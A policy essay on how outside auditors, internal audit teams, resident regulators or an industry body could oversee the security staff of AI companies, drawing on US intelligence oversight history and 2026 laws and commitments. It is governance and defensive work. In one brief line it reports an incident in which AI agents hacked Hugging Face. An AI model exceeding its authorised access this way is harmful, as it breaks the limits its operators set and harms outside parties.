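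Anthropic has also published unflattering facts about its own monitoring. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The report also described unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for this candor, since it could have kept some of these failures quiet. But outsiders can't tell how many other incidents a company found and left out, or how many its monitors missed.

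Outside investigations of incidents are short and voluntary. METR briefly investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complained that evaluators get six days to investigate and then have to explain what the developer did not let them do.

### Which rules are in force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should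 check. In Anthropic's description of the accord, companies pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators." If an evaluator of models is enough, a company could keep the pledge without letting anyone examine its security staff.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union go further in some respects.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
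| In force? | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Must companies hire an outside auditor? | No | No | No, but EU officials can evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts |
| When must they report serious incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 5 days for theft of weights |
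| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes, employees who handle the most serious risks | It adds no special protection | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower law since August 2026 |

California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders. Companies may not make materially false statements about following their published frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. But nobody has to test whether the published description is true. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a writer who was about to join OpenAI, asks how anyone can know that companies follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory annual audits.

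California's incident rules also leave out much of what a security team handles. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught an administrator copying a model might have nothing to report. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified either, since its direct effects were minor. The EU's voluntary code is stricter about theft. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the infrastructure they run on, but it does not provide for routine outside audits of security staff.

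Of California's rules for AI developers, the whistleblower protections are the most likely to bring out information from inside a company's security team. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which should include some security staff. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law directly to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their officers and directors on the complaints every quarter, except anyone a complaint accuses. The urgent-concern procedure for intelligence employees lacks that safeguard, and under it a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard went to Gabbard herself. The California rules would not protect someone in Edward Snowden's position, because they do not cover contractors.

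### What no outsider checks

As far as published documents show, no outsider audits the people who run an AI company's security. No outsider has reported reviewing a sample of administrators' sessions, or comparing administrators' logs with a second record that the administrators can't alter. Commercial auditors may test whether two people approved each request for access, but the companies choose what those audits cover and the public does not see the results. No outside body routinely reviews how a company investigates an employee it suspects, or whether it investigates its own security staff as thoroughly as everyone else. If an administrator copied a model and deleted the log entry, a colleague might notice, but published documents describe no outside check that would catch it.

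## Applying the intelligence precedent to AI companies

The six AI companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, so they must soon decide what those auditors may see. They agreed that the auditors would "monitor model safety," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The agreed wording does not clearly cover the people who run a company's security, and auditing them would take a broader mandate. The history of US intelligence oversight suggests what that mandate should include, though some of the lessons change because companies differ from agencies.

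### How companies differ from agencies

An AI company can choose its auditor, negotiate what the auditor sees and end the contract. An agency has no such control over an inspector general appointed by the president. The company also usually pays its auditor, whereas Congress funds inspectors general. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries and draws on earlier research about auditors. It rates auditors chosen by the audited firm as potentially lenient, because they want the firm to choose them again.

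Secrecy also works differently at AI companies. Disclosing classified information can be a crime, but by default no classification law covers a company's security logs, so a company could already admit an outsider under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that privacy law still restricts access to some data and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Classification could also come later, since testing advanced models will produce findings that matter to national security. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) warns that secrecy designations expand when nobody defines their limits.

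Security staff at an AI company do most of their work on computers, which can copy each log entry to an outside machine as it is written. Such copies would make it hard for the company to destroy evidence the way the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes.

A federal regulator would not depend on the company's goodwill, but the president could probably fire its leaders at will, because it would exercise power over private companies, which the Supreme Court treated in *Slaughter* as executive power. A private auditor avoids that problem, but the company can drop it. Anyone who oversees an AI company is therefore likely to depend on either the president or the company, and the details of the arrangement determine how much.

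### Getting in and seeing the records

The White House controlled access to Stellar Wind, and the NSA's inspector general did not learn of the program until ten months after it began. AI companies also have restricted projects, and their security staff often control who can open which system. An auditor who relies on those staff for a list of systems may never hear about the most sensitive ones. The auditor's contract should therefore require a full list of accounts with privileged access, which the auditor can compare with a record that the security team does not keep, such as the finance department's bills for computing. If the company pays for servers that do not appear on the list, the auditor can ask about them.

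Once inside the company, the auditor needs a right to see records without having to persuade someone each time. FBI lawyers delayed their inspector general's reviews for months by citing secrecy laws, and no senior official had to defend the refusals. A contract can avoid this by granting access to everything and requiring a named executive to sign any exception. That executive should have to explain the exception to the board within days, as a CIA director who halts an inquiry must explain why to Congress within seven days.

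Brundage and colleagues also propose a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it counts the refusal against the company. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but it works only when the auditor knows the withheld record exists.

The auditor also needs a place to work that the audited staff cannot monitor. Senate investigators kept their notes on RDINet, a CIA-run network, and CIA technicians used their administrator rights to search those notes. An auditor at an AI company could read logs on the company's network but keep notes, drafts and emails on the auditor's own computers.

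Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could protect sensitive information by giving auditors monitored corporate devices. That may suit a study of a model's abilities, but in an audit of the security team it would let the audited staff see whose sessions the auditor was reading. The METR staff who now work at Anthropic use company equipment, so they would face this problem if they began examining its administrators.

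### Checking the work and acting on it

The auditor can then sample administrators' sessions, but the sample will miss any session the log didn't record, as the FBI's unrecorded searches showed. The auditor should test the log before relying on it, and choose the sample without telling the security team in advance. The company and the auditor should also agree in writing on what counts as improper access, to avoid a long dispute like the one between the FBI and its auditors.

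The auditor can detect tampering with the log without storing all of it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the company's system sent the auditor a hash of each new batch of entries every few minutes, the auditor could later read the log at the company and recalculate the hashes. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed or deleted something, but not what. Recovering the original entries would require a full copy that the administrators cannot delete, which a storage firm answering to the board could hold.

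Complaints should not have to pass through the people accused in them. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard stalled partly because her own office had to give instructions for sending it. At an AI company, the security team may monitor employees' email and laptops, so even an anonymous channel is risky if it runs on company systems. Employees and contractors should be able to reach the auditor without using those systems, and a complaint should go to the board automatically if nobody acts on it by a set date.

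Protecting the auditor from removal is harder. A judge thought President Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. A contract could set a term of several years, require a board vote to end it early and make the remaining fee due immediately if the company does so. Dismissing the auditor would then save the company no money, but it could still let the company escape scrutiny, so the auditor also needs the right to announce the dismissal and give reasons. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multiyear agreements that tie a company's funding for evaluators to access to its models, including internal ones, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either.

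Findings also need consequences. Congress often acted on overseers' reports when a law was about to expire, and an audit certificate can work similarly. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level when a company makes a material change that invalidates them. But the lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 created little immediate pressure, because existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting. A lapsed certificate would therefore need an immediate consequence, such as the loss of insurance cover or government contracts. The White House accord has no such penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

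### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for outside audits, which defines four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level gives more confidence in an audit's conclusions but requires more time and access. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
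| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Models through an ordinary interface, written statements, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
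| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

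The proposal covers insider theft and examines the whole company instead of a single model. It warns that a company can protect its public product well while leaving the storage for its model weights exposed. It also states what each level would miss, so it is easy to compare with the history of intelligence oversight.

At level 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That assumption would have failed at the CIA, which gave Congress inaccurate accounts of its interrogations for years. Level 3 covers most concealment, but auditors still assume that the monitoring works as intended. At an AI company, the security team runs much of the monitoring, so a dishonest administrator could attack the monitoring that auditors rely on. Tamper-evident logs appear only at level 4, a level that Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today.

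Level 4 is so hard largely because it requires checking computing hardware for hidden training runs, even when a company is trying to cheat. Copying administrators' logs to an independent machine is much less work, and a company could do it as part of a level 2 audit without waiting for the rest of level 4 to become practical.

Payment is another weak point at the lower levels. Level 3 requires that the money come from someone other than the audited company. At level 2, auditors must disclose their terms, avoid relying too much on one client and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a company they audit. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees usually threatens the auditor's independence, but there are so few leading AI companies that auditors may have trouble staying below that limit.

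### Internal audit that reports to the board

An internal audit function is a team that checks a company's controls and reports to the board, so it is independent of the managers it audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work at an AI developer. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, proposes a plan of audits and the board approves it. The team could examine models, the technical systems around them, or how the company makes decisions.

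Audits of the technical systems would cover access controls, logging, monitoring and the protection of model weights, which make up most of the security function's work. Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to cost less than audits of models, because ordinary computer security auditors already have many of the skills. The results should also stay valid longer, since access controls change more slowly than models. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists and give each person only the access their work requires.

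This arrangement resembles an inspector general's office and shares its advantage of being close to the files. But an inspector general also reports to Congress, while an internal audit team reports to a board that may want to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough on its own.

The history of the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing supports their caution. The FBI never fully staffed the office, then decided to merge it into another division. A company could weaken its auditors in the same way without announcing it. One remedy is to send the internal team's reports to an outside auditor and notify that auditor whenever the board cancels an audit or replaces the chief audit executive.

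The boards should at least have committees ready to receive such reports. The companies that signed the White House accord will aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers also calls for companies to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks.

### Resident officials

Under regulatory supervision, officials have broad powers to gather information and wide discretion over what to examine. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve their aims and where those aims justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks supervising AI developers meets this test.

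US regulators supervise nuclear power plants and large banks continuously. Nuclear inspectors have permanent offices at the plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The supervisors read frequent reports, meet staff at all levels and investigate further when something seems wrong.

Supervisors would have a big advantage over the intelligence committees, which depend mostly on what agencies tell them. An official who follows one company for years learns which systems it has and which of its answers sound odd. The company also could not end the arrangement, because it would be set by law instead of a contract. But supervisors still rely on the company to organize much of the information, so they too would need an independent copy of the logs.

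The supervisors' main weakness would be their dependence on the president. After the president fired inspectors general in 2025, many of their offices kept working under career staff, and a supervisory agency might do the same. But the president could replace its leaders with people who would overlook a favored company or pursue a disfavored one. Supervisors would also struggle to investigate improper requests that the government itself made to a company's security team. The phone-records program depended on private companies, and the overseers who knew about it could not tell the public.

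Stein and colleagues offer a middle course. They want public officials to take part directly in the most intrusive tests of AI models. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They think private firms could carry out security audits under public oversight, because such audits are well established elsewhere.

US nuclear cybersecurity, one of the nine industries studied, suggests a larger public role in auditing AI companies. There, public officials judge the audits and collect evidence alongside the companies' own staff. Across the nine industries, officials tended to be more involved when information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. Audits of administrators who can tamper with evidence fit both conditions well.

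### An industry-funded body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that oversees US brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and participation would later become a condition of selling in the United States.

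Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered a plan of this type that month. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A private body could hire faster and pay more than a government agency, and the president could not fire its staff directly. It could also compare companies, so a firm whose administrators never seemed to break any rules would stand out. But Hassabis's proposal concerns testing models before release, so the body would not oversee administrators' conduct between releases unless its founders broadened its job.

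Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend writing safety standards only with money from outside the industry, but letting companies pay for shared testing tools.

FINRA limits the industry's influence by requiring more public than industry members on its board. That rule dates from a 1996 enforcement case against its predecessor, and FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The founders of an AI body should expect its members to seek more control once the scandal that led to its creation has faded.

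The closest intelligence precedent for an AI industry body is the Integrity Committee, through which inspectors general police one another. The committee had trouble finding offices willing to investigate a colleague, and the cases that GAO examined ran far past their deadline. AI companies compete with each other, so they might be more willing to investigate a rival, but they might also go easy on one to avoid being investigated in turn. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

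The table compares the four proposals on the points that mattered most in the intelligence cases.

| | Outside auditor, level 2 | Internal audit | Resident officials | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Usually the company | The company | The government, often through fees on companies | The industry |
| Who could remove the overseer? | The company | The board | Probably the president | The body's own board |
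| Who would see the findings? | The company, with a summary for the public | The board | The government | The body and the federal agency above it |
| Would it check administrators? | Only if the contract covers them | Yes, if the board approves | Yes, if the law covers them | Not as proposed |

The proposals depend on different people, so combining some of them would be safer than relying on one. For example, a board could suppress an internal audit, but that would be harder if an outside auditor also received the report. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that inspects the auditors of US public companies. It could set standards and withdraw accreditation. Somebody would still have to appoint and check that body, but a careless auditor would risk losing its accreditation as well as a client.

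### Objections to outside inspection

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's top targets for spies. An audit of security staff can avoid much of this danger because the auditor needs staff lists, access logs and records of investigations rather than the models, and can read most of these records at the company. Using a separate team for each company would also prevent one dishonest auditor from learning everything.

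Some risk would remain, since a thief could use logs and monitoring rules to learn how to avoid detection. None of the known disclosures of Stellar Wind came from overseers, which is somewhat reassuring. But few overseers had access to the program, so this does not show how safe a large auditing industry would be.

Companies may also object that inspection slows their work. Some FBI officials similarly worried that staff were searching Section 702 data too little after the rules tightened. Requiring approval before each action would burden a company most, especially in an emergency.

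If the auditor reviews the log afterwards, an administrator can still act at once. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of security systems to cause less delay than audits of models, because they usually sit outside the main path to a release. Security staff would still spend time answering questions, so a company could reasonably ask for a limit on routine requests, provided the auditor can exceed it to investigate a suspected breach.

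The most difficult objection is capture. Auditors who spend years with the same people may come to share their views or hope for a job with them. Bank and nuclear regulators' defenses include moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years and making them wait before joining a company they oversaw. The Senate similarly limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years, but dropped the limit after the 9/11 Commission argued that members needed time to build up knowledge.

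An AI auditor would face the same choice in a field with few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a company's recent employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. A company could also have a different firm repeat a small part of each audit. If the second firm found breaches that the first missed, the board would have evidence of carelessness or capture without judging anyone's loyalty.

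### A hypothetical case

Suppose an administrator on a company's security team can open employees' private sessions with the company's internal AI model, but the rules allow this only when an automated alert has flagged a session. Over several months the administrator opens 30 sessions that had no alert, to see what colleagues are writing about a dispute at work. The administrator's manager finds out and is embarrassed, because the team has just assured the board that its controls work. The manager tells the administrator to stop, reports nothing and wants no one else to find out.

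| Safeguard | If the security team controls it | If someone else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of opened sessions | The manager can have the entries deleted | An outside copy keeps them |
| Written reason for each opening | Someone can add a false reason later | The copy shows when each reason was written |
| Sample of sessions for review | The manager can choose a harmless period | The auditor picks at random from the whole year |
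| Complaint channel | The manager may learn who complained | The auditor hears from the employee directly |
| Notice to employees whose sessions somebody opened | The manager can turn it off | The employees can ask why |

The outside copy of the log is the most important safeguard, because several others depend on it. If administrators opened 10,000 sessions that year, a random sample of 300 would have about a 59 percent chance of including at least one of the 30 improper ones. The auditor could do better by having a computer compare every opened session with the list of alerts, which would flag all 30 as long as that list also had an outside copy. Some flagged sessions would have innocent explanations, such as an urgent repair, so the auditor would need to ask about each one before accusing anyone.

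Automatic notice to employees would also help, because people cannot challenge surveillance they do not know about. If the system notified employees 30 days after an administrator opened their sessions, a colleague involved in the dispute might recognize what had happened. The company would need an exception for real investigations of suspected theft, and someone outside the security team should approve each use of it. Otherwise the manager could hide the 30 sessions by labeling them an investigation.

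These safeguards might not expose the case if the manager had been involved from the start, because the two could have created false alerts before each session. The outside copy would then show 30 entries that looked proper, with reasons written at the right time. An auditor might notice that the alerts all concerned people on one side of a dispute, but only if the auditor knew about the dispute, most likely from a colleague who trusted the complaint channel enough to use it.
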